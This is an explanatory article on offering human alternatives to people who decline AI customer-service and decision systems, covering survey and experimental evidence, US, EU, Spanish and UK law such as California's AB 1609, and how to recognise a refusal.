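# Human alternatives for people who decline to be handled by an AI system

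## What it means to decline an AI system, and how often people do

A human alternative is an arrangement that lets someone who does not want to be handled by an AI system deal with a member of staff instead. Companies, public bodies and employers now use AI systems for work that their staff used to do, such as answering customers, taking in claims and interviewing applicants, and some people would rather not deal with these systems.

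Suppose a bank customer finds a $240 charge on her statement that she does not recognise. She opens the bank's app, and a chatbot asks her to pick a reason for the dispute from a menu. None of the reasons fits, because she did buy something from the shop, but she did not make this purchase. She types that she wants to talk to a person.

Colorado's unemployment benefits system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human option was readily available, and many people could not access their benefits. The case appears in the White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of a 2022 policy paper on automated systems.

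A man applying for a warehouse job receives a link to an interview that an AI system will conduct and score. He stammers, and he worries about what the software will make of his pauses. He would rather talk to a person, but the invitation came with a deadline and from an address that takes no replies. (He and the bank customer are invented. The Colorado applicants were real.)

### Declining beforehand and appealing afterwards

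While the chatbot questions the bank customer, she is under *automated handling*, meaning that an AI system conducts the conversation, collects the information or makes the decision in place of a member of staff. Her message is a *refusal*, an expressed wish not to be handled by the AI system. A refusal can take any words or none, so repeatedly pressing zero also counts. If the bank acts on her refusal, the transfer of the customer and her case to an employee is the *handover*. The *human route* is the whole process from first contact to outcome, so it can take a month even if the handover takes ten seconds. The *AI route* is the process she would have followed had she accepted the chatbot.

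Now suppose she never objects, and the chatbot passes her on because it has no authority to refund that much money. This is a *failure escalation*, a transfer made because the AI system cannot do the task, whether or not the person asked for it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied such transfers on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, where human workers supervised an AI system that handled routine customer chats. Monitoring software sent a chat to the supervisor when the AI system could not solve the problem or when the customer showed frustration. As Wang and colleagues define them, neither trigger requires the customer to ask for a person. Transfers triggered by frustration are harder to classify, because frustration may be the only sign that a customer is declining the AI system.

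Suppose, finally, that she answers all the chatbot's questions and the bank's software rejects her claim. She appeals, and an employee looks at it again. This is *human review*. It only partly meets the wish to deal with a person, though organisations sometimes offer it as if it fully did. She can get it only after a rejection, and she is out of pocket in the meantime. If she objected to the conversation with the chatbot itself, a review can't remedy that. The employee works from a file that the chatbot put together, under whichever menu heading she settled for, so the thing she wanted to explain may be missing. The employee also starts from a decision already made, and people tend to defer to a machine's output (automation bias).

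The White House text describes a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people whose files contained small discrepancies. They had wages withheld and tax returns seized, with no chance to explain themselves and no review by a person. A later review would have been far better than none, but only a review before the penalties took effect could have prevented the losses.

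Review still has advantages. It reserves scarce staff time for cases where the decision went against someone, and a person who cares only about the result may find a quick and thorough review nearly as good as having a human from the start. It also protects people who were content to use the AI system until they saw its decision. Americans appear to want both review and the option to decline AI. In a survey of 4,073 US adults for Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, 53% said that an option to opt out of AI-based decisions would raise their trust in a financial company's use of AI, and 50% said the same of a simple way to dispute or appeal such decisions.

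### What exactly is being refused

A customer who says "I want to talk to someone" has not made clear what she objects to. The simplest interpretation is that she does not want to talk to a machine, and transferring her to a person resolves that objection.

She may instead object to a machine making the decision. She might then be happy to type her story into the chatbot, as long as an employee decides the case. Being transferred to an employee who can only read out the software's decision would not help her. Many people seem to share this objection. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, although 27% use AI every day. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read medical scans if an AI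 tool had proved more accurate than a human, 81% wanted AI and a human together, and only 14% wanted the human alone. The 81% should not be counted as people who decline AI, because they want it used alongside a human.

An objection to the use of her data is harder to honour. By the time the bank transfers her to a person, the chatbot already has her description of what happened. And if the bank runs recordings of staff calls through an AI system, that system will process her data even when she speaks to a person. To honour her objection, the bank would have to ask before it collects anything and then keep the whole case out of its AI tools.

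Finally, the employee who takes over may also be using AI, a possibility few customers will think of. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this arrangement, also at Taobao. Customers there start with a chatbot and can move to a human agent in the same chat window if it does not solve the problem. Alibaba gave a random selection of agents an AI assistant that diagnosed the problem and drafted messages, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. A customer who had moved to a human agent might therefore still be reading sentences written by a language model.

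On average, those customers had shorter chats and gave higher ratings, and the share who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. But with the assistant, the best agents' ratings fell and more of their customers came back. These results give little support to a general fear that AI help for staff makes the service worse. A customer who asked for a person, and believes she has one, may still have a complaint. An organisation that promises "a human" ought to decide whether it means a human who writes their own replies, and tell people which it is.

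### Why people refuse

Many people have found that the machine didn't work. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people to recall a recent customer service episode. Between 34% and 42% of those who had used a chatbot said it resolved their request, against 79% to 87% for live agents. Chatbots were far quicker to reach, with more than three quarters of their users waiting under a minute, but users still rated them 2.2 out of 5, against 3.1 for live agents. These figures rely on people's memories, and the gap has probably narrowed because companies can now buy better chatbots. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, found that when the software failed to recognise callers' speech during a call, demand for human service and complaints both rose. A caller whose accent the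 software handles badly has an obvious reason to give up on it, and some refusals that look like impatience may well be due to language.

Other people want to explain themselves or to bargain. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops where 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed AI in stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and law enforcement. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks, but tied to rigid criteria and largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgement. They feared losing what Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. The bank customer whose problem is not on the menu wants this same flexibility.

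The workshops took place in late 2019 and used hypothetical scenarios, and language models have since become much better at following an unusual story. That only partly answers the complaint about rigidity, because negotiation also depends on authority. A chatbot that follows every detail of a customer's story still cannot waive a rule unless the bank has allowed it to, and neither can a human clerk who lacks that discretion.

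Dignity is harder to define. The workshop participants talked about compassion and humanity, and respondents to a consumer survey by the market research firm Metrigy gave empathy, a better grasp of the issue, and more assurance of a proper resolution as reasons for preferring human agents. Other customers object to how the company values them. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments in which customers disliked service bots because they saw them as a way for the company to cut costs at the customers' expense. A more capable chatbot will not do much to address that objection.

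Some disabled people need a human alternative, rather than just preferring one, because the automated process does not work for them at all. The White House text gives the example of signature-matching software for postal ballots, which is less reliable for voters with mental or physical disabilities. It also notes that the law may require a human alternative as a "reasonable accommodation", an adjustment that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms.

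Some people do not want an AI system to have their information, but others feel that dealing with a person is more intrusive. Roddel (2025), reporting research led by Jianna Jin at the University of Notre Dame, describes shoppers who would rather deal with a chatbot than a human when buying diarrhoea medicine or acne cream, even when they are alone at home. A benefit claimant with an embarrassing illness could easily feel the same, which is a reason to offer the human route without imposing it.

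### What people say and what they choose

Opinion polls suggest strong demand for dealing with humans. In the most direct poll, released in June 2026, Johns Hopkins University researchers asked 2,122 US adults about a legal right to deal with a person. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that about 73% wanted such a right in government, 74% in education and essential services, 76% in legal proceedings and 79% in medical and mental health care. Support crossed party lines and extended to daily users of AI.

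These figures show what respondents thought the law should provide, not how many people will refuse an AI system. People can want an option to exist without intending to use it. Similarly, the 79% who wanted the right when an AI system "decides against you" were supporting human review, and their answers don't show who would have declined the system at the outset. The Independent does not give the full wording of the questions or the sampling method, and wording can matter a good deal when respondents give up nothing by supporting a right.

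Commercial surveys of customers show similar results. Gartner (2026), a research firm, asked 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 87% called it essential that a company using generative AI also provide a way to reach a human. In the same survey, 50% said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, so many people evidently like using AI but still want the option of a human. Metrigy found that 84.9% of consumers preferred a human agent to an AI one, and 80.1% still did when assured that either would resolve the issue.

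The results differ when people have to live with their choice. In a preliminary test by Kagan and colleagues, 113 paid participants spent 20 seconds with a chatbot and 20 seconds with a "live agent" that performed identically, then picked one of them for another 40 seconds. Fifty-six, just under half, chose the agent. In a second test with a more complicated process, 49 of 100 people did.

The main experiment made the two routes differ as they do in life. The agent always solved the problem, but only after a wait in line. The chatbot answered at once and solved it with probability *p*; if it failed, the participant had to wait in line for an agent after all. The expected times are

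- agent: *wait* + *service*
- chatbot: *chatbot time* + (1 − *p*) × (*wait* + *service*)

When every stage takes 20 seconds and *p* is one half, each route takes 40 seconds on average. If *p* rises to three quarters, the chatbot's average falls to 30 seconds, so anyone who cared only about time would choose it. Participants made 33 such choices and then sat through three of them in real time, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. When the chatbot would have saved time, the share of participants who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than predicted for people who care only about time.

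That shortfall arose mostly because people avoided a first stage that might fail and send them on to a second, which Kagan and colleagues call "gatekeeper aversion". Most of it appeared even when the labels were removed and participants chose between two unnamed processes. Telling people that one of them was a chatbot lowered its share by a further 0 to 10 points, with a clearer effect when the waits were longer. In customer service, many people probably refuse an AI system because they expect to end up with a human anyway and see no point in explaining their problem twice. A more capable system, or a faster transfer when it fails, should win some of them back, but it would not help people who object to dealing with AI at all.

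Four in five of Metrigy's respondents preferred a human on equal terms, but only half of the experiment's participants did. Part of the reason may be that survey respondents have used chatbots before and do not believe that the terms would be equal. The experiment also differed from a real service problem. Waiting 40 seconds at a screen for a fixed payment is not much like disputing a charge, and the "live agent" in the preliminary tests was simulated. When the researchers later used real assistants in a live chat, aversion to the chatbot rose by a small but significant amount. The one-half figure is therefore likely to be too low for real customers with real problems, though by how much is unknown.

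Neither figure is a refusal rate. Measuring one would require a live service that offered the choice plainly and counted refusals separately from transfers made because the AI failed, and no customer service operation seems to have published such a count. The evidence from hiring is better, because researchers have let real applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer. A company planning its human alternative would do best to offer the choice to a random sample of its own customers and record what they choose.

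### From pressing zero to the Blueprint

Telephone callers have long had a crude way to refuse an automated system, which is to press zero and hope for an operator. Companies that automated their call centres often kept that option by convention, but could drop it whenever they liked. In October 2022 the US government tried to turn the option into a general principle. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and the fifth concerned human alternatives.

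Under that principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human "where appropriate", which depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, on accessibility and on the need to protect the public from especially harmful effects. They should also have timely access to a person if the system fails or makes an error, or if they want to contest its result. The principle therefore covers refusal, failure escalation and human review, but the right to decline beforehand is weaker than the other two because "where appropriate" qualifies only the opt-out.

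Under the stricter accompanying guidance, organisations should give brief, clear notice of the opt-out, keep the human process timely and free of unreasonable burdens, and make sure nobody is worse off for choosing it. The White House also wanted them to report aggregate statistics on who chooses the human alternative. If companies had done so, the refusal rates missing from the research would be public.

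The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights carried a disclaimer that it was non-binding and not government policy. Its influence was indirect. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the related guidance to federal agencies built on it. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website the same day, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025), which credits it with a profound influence on state and local laws. The text is still available in the Biden White House archive.

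Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped to write the Blueprint, said in *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the industry had long asked for lighter regulation while arguing that companies could adopt many of these principles voluntarily. With the order gone, he said, a "live experiment" was under way that would test that argument. The current administration published its own National Policy Framework for AI on 20 March 2026. The framework is a set of recommendations to Congress, according to Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026), and like the Blueprint it does not bind companies. Removing the Blueprint did not take away any legal right, because it had never created one, and anyone who wants to insist on dealing with a person has to find a law that requires companies to provide one.

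## Deciding where a human alternative must be offered

Few people would defend a right to have a human answer every question about opening hours, or a rule that let software stop someone's benefits with nobody to appeal to. The dispute over a right to decline AI concerns the many cases between these extremes. Anyone building a human alternative needs to know the arguments because they support different remedies. Some are reasons to provide a person to talk to, while others could be addressed by having a person make the decision, or even by better software.

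### The case for a right to decline

Software that sorts people uses only the facts its designers thought to collect. The bank's menu, for instance, has no category for the customer's $240 charge. An employee can recognize that a fact matters even if nobody planned for it. Language models have weakened this argument for offering a human, but it still holds wherever a chatbot has to assign a problem to a preset category before anything can be done about it.

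People who decline may also know something about their own case that an average error rate doesn't reflect. Suppose, with invented figures, that software wrongly rejects 20 of every 1,000 valid claims and that staff would wrongly reject 40. Sending everyone to staff would double the mistakes. But suppose only 50 of the 1,000 claimants choose a person, because their circumstances are unusual, and the software would have wrongly rejected 12 of them. If staff wrongly reject 2 of the 50 and the software wrongly rejects 8 of the other 950, the total falls from 20 to 10. If the 50 had declined at random, the software would have wrongly rejected only 1 of them, staff would have wrongly rejected 2, and the total would have risen to 21.

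A right to decline can reduce errors even where staff are less accurate on average, but only if people tend to refuse when the software would have misjudged their case. An organisation can test this by running refused cases through the software afterwards, with the person's permission, and comparing its results with the staff's decisions. Software also repeats its mistakes, so every claimant with the same unusual feature gets the same wrong answer however often they try, whereas a second clerk may notice what the first one missed.

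The need for free consent is another reason to offer a human alternative. Under the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. A customer who clicks "continue" because the chatbot is the only way to dispute a charge has given little real consent. Customers can choose another bank before they open an account, as is often argued, but changing banks does little to help once the money has gone. Someone claiming unemployment benefit cannot go elsewhere, because only one office pays it.

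In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement in their turn, and that a machine never is. Making the machine more accurate would not answer this objection. The argument is strongest in a criminal court. It seems weak in a dispute over a late parcel, where the employee on the phone is not judging anyone.

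Trade unions add an argument about jobs. The Communications Workers of America sponsored California's new customer service law, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) records the supporters' alarm at how fast chatbots are displacing workers. Job losses may be a good reason to employ people, but they do little to show why a particular customer should be able to reach a person.

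### The case against it

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision. He considers decisions by the state, in areas such as bail and welfare, and tests four possible grounds for the right: humans might be more accurate across the population; people might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons; machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual; and machine decisions might harm third parties. He concludes that none of these supports a general right. Human officials also generalise from past cases, and they cannot always give the true reasons for their decisions. Huq would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court against inaccurate or unfair software.

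Huq's alternative, a well-calibrated machine decision, works for decisions, but much of what people refuse in customer service is the conversation before a decision. The bank customer cannot get her complaint into a form that anyone could decide on, and better calibration will not help with that. She also cannot tell from outside whether the bank's software is well calibrated, so a human route gives her some protection until somebody has checked.

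The best-known evidence that humans can make worse decisions than an algorithm comes from bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City cases and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. In their simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% with no more crime. They measured crime mainly as failure to appear in court. A defendant with a right to decline the algorithm might choose a judge because he expected leniency, and the public would bear the risk.

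Bail decisions suit an algorithm unusually well because there is one outcome to predict and a long record of past cases. A disputed card payment depends on what happened on one occasion, often with no record of the right answer, and if a customer insists on a human reviewer, the reviewer's mistakes will mostly harm her. This is not true of dishonest claimants, who will choose whichever route is easier to fool, so a bank needs the same checks on evidence in both the human and automated routes.

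Customers who are happy with the chatbot help pay for the staff who serve those who refuse it. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's bill partly because it expected higher costs for consumers (CalChamber, 2026). The increase depends on how many people refuse the chatbot. If, for example, a contact costs 50 cents with a chatbot and $8 with a person, and one customer in ten refuses the chatbot, the average contact costs $1.25. That is two and a half times the cost with a chatbot-only service, but less than a sixth of the cost with one staffed only by people. A company could charge refusers the difference, but the charge would fall on disabled people and others who cannot use the chatbot.

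The last objection is that the human may only rubber-stamp the machine's output. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Worse, the presence of a human can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate. This is a serious objection to human review, where the employee starts from the machine's answer. It counts for much less against declining beforehand, because the employee can decide without seeing a machine's answer, provided the organisation keeps AI recommendations off their screen.

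Huq's argument makes it hard to defend a general right to have humans make every decision. A right to reach a person is easier to defend because it keeps good software available to everyone who wants it and helps people who have information the software cannot use. Legislators have mostly chosen this narrower right.

### California's AB 1609

The strongest protection for refusal in American customer service is California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026 as Chapter 733 of that year's statutes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. Their customers have the right only if they live in California, as determined by their account address, regardless of where they are when they contact the business. The law also mentions service to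 prospective customers, who may not have an account address to show where they live.

The law covers only paid services. It excludes "services or parts of services" that offer a free option with a chance to pay later, so someone with a free email account probably has no right to deal with a person, even if they depend heavily on that account. If the exclusion is read broadly, even a paying subscriber could lack that right when the same service has a free tier.

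During regular business hours, a covered business must give customers a simple way to request a human agent on every platform where it provides customer service. A commonly understood command, menu choice or spoken request is enough. The customer does not have to try the chatbot first or give a reason, so the law protects people who refuse to use the chatbot as well as those it has failed to help. A business can still rely on a chatbot alone outside regular business hours, which are the hours when it customarily runs customer service. The definition includes ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven.

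Once a customer has asked, the business must make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect her to an agent within 15 minutes, or
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which an agent will call or connect.

The business appears to have the choice, so it could answer every request with a next-day appointment and never connect anyone within 15 minutes. Pharmacies can also choose to return the call within one business hour. Once an agent picks up, the business must make a good faith effort to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total time for holds, waits and escalations to one hour. These limits do not require a business to answer an email, web form or voicemail within 15 minutes. A company with no telephone service on 1 January 2027 need not start one if customers can promptly reach an agent some other way.

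Compliance then depends almost entirely on whether the business made a "good faith effort". It does so by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. A 40-minute wait therefore does not by itself prove a violation. A prosecutor would have to examine the business's staffing plans and demand forecasts and show that they were not a reasonable attempt to meet the limits. A company preparing for January should write down its standards now and keep records of the resulting waits.

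The exemptions cover some of the places where people most need a human. Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything connected with care, including appointments and bills. Credit reporting agencies are exempt altogether, although an error in a credit file can prevent someone from getting a mortgage. Telephone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. Emergencies, outages and unforeseeable events excuse any business. Separate rules cover public bodies and employers' dealings with job applicants. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and customers cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

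The bill began much stricter. When it was introduced in January 2026, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) presented it as a balance between continued automation and a right to speak with a human in a reasonable time. The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that the allowed wait grew longer as the bill was amended. Zbur's January text declared an intention to require human help within five minutes, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day, and to make companies track their compliance. The March text made the five-minute limit an unconditional requirement, capped total hold time at ten minutes and required online businesses to open a telephone line.

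Business groups called that infeasible, and Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the five-minute limit as too rigid. On 14 April Zbur raised that limit to fifteen minutes and the ten-minute cap to an hour, added "good faith effort" and dropped the compulsory telephone line. The April text still let the customer choose between an agent as soon as feasible and an appointment, and between text, email and telephone. In June Zbur removed those choices and added the lenient definition of good faith. Some summaries still describe older versions, so the chaptered text is a safer basis for planning. GovBuddy's summary, for instance, mentions the attorney general's power to issue regulations, which Zbur had removed.

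The 15-minute limit is longer than most people say they would wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes a survey of 594 consumers by Ori Faran's company, in which 81% would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait eleven minutes or more, together less than a quarter of the whole sample. If these answers are any guide, a company could meet the 15-minute limit every time and still see most people who refuse the AI hang up or go back to it. A company that wants people to use its human route should aim for five minutes, even if the law allows fifteen.

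### Food delivery and New York City

California had adopted a narrower rule a year earlier. AB 578, signed in October 2025, applies to food delivery platforms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Food delivery platforms* (2025) names DoorDash, Uber Eats and Grubhub among them. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 578* (2025), a platform must have a clear and conspicuous feature for contacting a natural person, but it may use an automated system to address the problem. If that system fails, the platform must make sure that the customer can promptly reach a person. The right to a person therefore depends on the automated system failing, so a customer who simply does not want the chatbot may have to try it first.

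Someone also has to judge whether the automated system has failed. If a chatbot offers a $3 credit for a $30 meal that never came, the platform may consider the matter addressed even though the customer doesn't. AB 578 deals with part of this problem by requiring the platform to give a full refund for an undelivered or wrong order, unless it determines that the customer was responsible for the non-delivery or finds evidence of fraud. A customer with a clear right to a refund has less need to argue with a chatbot or a person. Restaurant Dive quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, as objecting to "automated runarounds".

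New York City proposed a broader rule on 20 October 2026. It would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The technology need not be AI, so old telephone menus count too. The mayor's administration called the proposal the first of its kind in the country, although California had adopted its law three weeks earlier.

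Accounts of the New York proposal differ on what it would require. Sundaram describes an option to talk to a person instead of the chatbot. Gold's *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (2026) describes a duty to connect people quickly if the chatbot cannot fulfil their request, which would be failure escalation. Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026), which covers the draft in more detail, reports that the city would presume a business is breaking the rule if it runs an automated system with no way to reach a person. It would then be up to the business to prove otherwise, whereas in California the prosecutor has to show that a company's effort fell short.

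Customers could ordinarily opt out in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent". They would then join a queue for a person and be told roughly how long they will wait. When no employee is free, or the wait would be unreasonable, the business could choose from seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address and a callback within a stated time. So the draft does not guarantee a live conversation. Brinsa quotes a member of the public who did not want one. This person had spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's AI telephone system just to leave a message about a prescription, and would have been content with voicemail. Voicemail is enough for some people who refuse an AI system, and it costs far less than a call centre.

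Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that businesses would also have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human. Fines would run from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third, and Brinsa adds that violators would owe restitution to the people they harmed. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Samuel Levine, the commissioner responsible, said the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would then have a transition period. He hopes other cities and states will copy the rule. Sundaram cites a count of more than 120 chatbot bills in 37 states, few if any of which focus on customer service.

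### Spain and the European Union

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, of 26 December 2025, applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications. They may not make an automated system the only way to get help, and callers can ask for a person. The target is to answer 95% of these telephone requests in under three minutes on average, a fifth of the Californian limit. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, so there is no evidence yet on whether they can meet the target or what it costs them.

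The EU as a whole has only partial rules. Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, covers financial services bought at a distance, such as a loan taken out through an app. If the seller uses online tools like chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract, so that they can understand what they are about to buy. After signing, they have this right only "in justified cases", a phrase that is easy to dispute, and other EU laws on particular financial products can apply instead. A European in the bank customer's position could try to rely on the directive, but it does not seem to have been written for disputed card payments.

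The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires marketplaces, social networks and similar services to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. When a user of a larger platform complains that it wrongly removed a post or suspended an account, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint.

A wider right has been under discussion for some years. In the review of consumer law that preceded the Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission asked the public whether people should be able to reach a human when a bot handles their complaint. It then proposed the Act, together with a directive, on 11 November 2026. Neither proposal gives anyone a general right to human contact yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have not adopted them and can still change the wording. It matters whether any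 text they adopt lets customers ask for a person at once or makes them wait for the chatbot to fail first.

### Article 22 and the right to a review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, and companies in Europe sometimes cite the regulation as the source of a right to a human. The article applies only when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A chatbot that only asks questions and passes on the answers makes no decision, so Article 22 does not give a customer the right to avoid talking to it.

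Organisations could try to avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a human who changes nothing, but courts have resisted this. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts, had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score a bank had used to refuse a loan. The agency could have argued that it had refused nobody, and the bank that its staff were involved in the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

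Even when all three conditions hold, an organisation may automate the decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, then, Article 22 provides most people with human review. The software refuses the loan applicant, who can then ask an employee to look again, with the disadvantages of starting from a decision already made.

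The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025 and still pending, would loosen Article 22 by rewriting it as a list of the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also settle a dispute over the word "necessary" by letting a lender treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Applicants could no longer object that the lender had staff who could have done the work, but they would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

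The United Kingdom has already gone further in this direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced Article 22 in British law. Organisations may now automate significant decisions in most circumstances, and the old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, so the rules still apply when an employee simply approves everything on the screen. But the Act usually gives applicants no right to prevent software from making the decision in the first place.

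### Working through a case

Where no law settles the matter, an organisation has to decide for itself what to offer, and it should decide for each kind of case separately. Refund disputes and questions about opening hours may arrive through the same chatbot and need different answers. Four questions are enough for most purposes:

1. **Stakes.** What does the person lose if the case goes wrong and stays wrong?
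2. **Reversibility.** Could a later review restore everything, and would it come in time?
3. **Error rate.** How often does the AI system fail in this kind of case, as opposed to all contacts taken together?
4. **Who is excluded.** Are there people who cannot use the system, because of a disability, their language, their equipment or a problem that it has no category for?

If the system excludes anyone, the organisation should offer a person from the start, whatever the other answers are. It should do the same if the loss would be grave and a review could not undo it, even if errors are rare. In the remaining cases it can compare the cost of a human contact with the loss that it would expect to prevent:

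expected loss = *error rate* × *share of errors never corrected* × *loss*

If the expected loss is larger, the organisation should offer a person from the start. If it is smaller, it is usually enough to transfer people to a member of staff when the AI system fails and to give them a reliable way to leave a message.

If the bank customer lives in California and the bank is large enough, AB 1609 probably obliges it to let her ask for a human agent, though the bank might argue that a card with no annual fee is not a paid service. Suppose no such law applies. She stands to lose $240, which would be a nuisance for some people but would leave others short of money for groceries. The loss is reversible because the bank can refund her later, but not indefinitely. If the charge is on a credit card, US law gives her 60 days from the first bill containing it to dispute it in writing, and messages to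 a chatbot may not count.

The bank should take the error rate from its own records. If it has none, it could use a 2023 Gartner survey that, Brinsa reports, New York City cites in the justification for its rule. In that survey, customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so an 83% failure rate is surely too high for a good one today. At that rate, and with a guess that one failure in four is never corrected, the expected loss is about $50, compared with the $8 assumed earlier for a human contact. If the chatbot fails in only 20% of disputes, the expected loss is $12, which is still more than $8. The failure rate would have to drop below about 13% for the chatbot to be cheaper.

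The bank can decide her case without the arithmetic. She cannot use the chatbot because none of the reasons it lists describes what happened to her, and other customers with unlisted problems will get stuck at the same point. The bank should offer a person next to the list, where she will see the option before she has to pick a false reason.

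## Recognising that someone is declining

If the bank puts a "Talk to a person" button next to the chatbot's list of reasons, a click on it needs no interpretation. But many people will overlook the button or telephone instead, and the software then has to infer from what they say or do whether they are declining it. It can leave someone with an AI system they have declined (a *missed refusal*), or send someone to staff when they had not refused and did not need to be transferred (a *needless transfer*).

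### What a refusal looks like

Explicit requests such as "agent" or "I want a person" are easy to recognise, but a simple keyword search can still make mistakes. It would flag "my travel agent booked it" because of the word "agent", and miss "is there anybody there?" because it contains none of the usual words.

Some people who ask "Are you a robot?" will want to leave if the answer is yes, and others are only curious. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) collects more than 2,500 ways of asking the question, so that developers can build chatbots that disclose that they are bots. It also includes over 2,500 messages that look similar but need a different reply, such as "You sound like a bot. Can I talk to a real person?" A chatbot that answered this only by confirming that it is a bot would ignore the request. The safest reply to the question alone is to answer honestly and offer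 to connect the person to a human, since anyone who was only curious can ignore the offer.

People also show that they have had enough without asking for a human. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) looked for signs in chat logs that a conversation was going badly. These signs included customers rephrasing their question, the software giving near-identical replies, and the software responding to a request for a human by saying it was not trained for that. Someone who asks the same thing three times may not object to AI, and moving them to staff would then be a failure escalation. The system doesn't need to determine whether someone objects to AI before offering a person.

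Silence is a weaker sign, because some callers stay quiet in the hope that the system will transfer them to an operator, while others are looking for their card. The job applicant who stammers could trigger a silence timer in the middle of a word. Hanging up is a clearer sign, but it comes too late for a transfer, so the company can only offer a later call from a person. Many companies have little incentive to do so, because a hang-up counts as a success in the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff.

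A caller who mentions that he is deaf, or who answers in Vietnamese, has not yet declined to use the AI system. He might be happy with a text chat, or with the same chatbot in his own language. The system should offer those options along with a person, without asking him to prove the need. It should also make this offer after several failed attempts to recognise someone's speech, because some people can't state their need in speech the software recognises.

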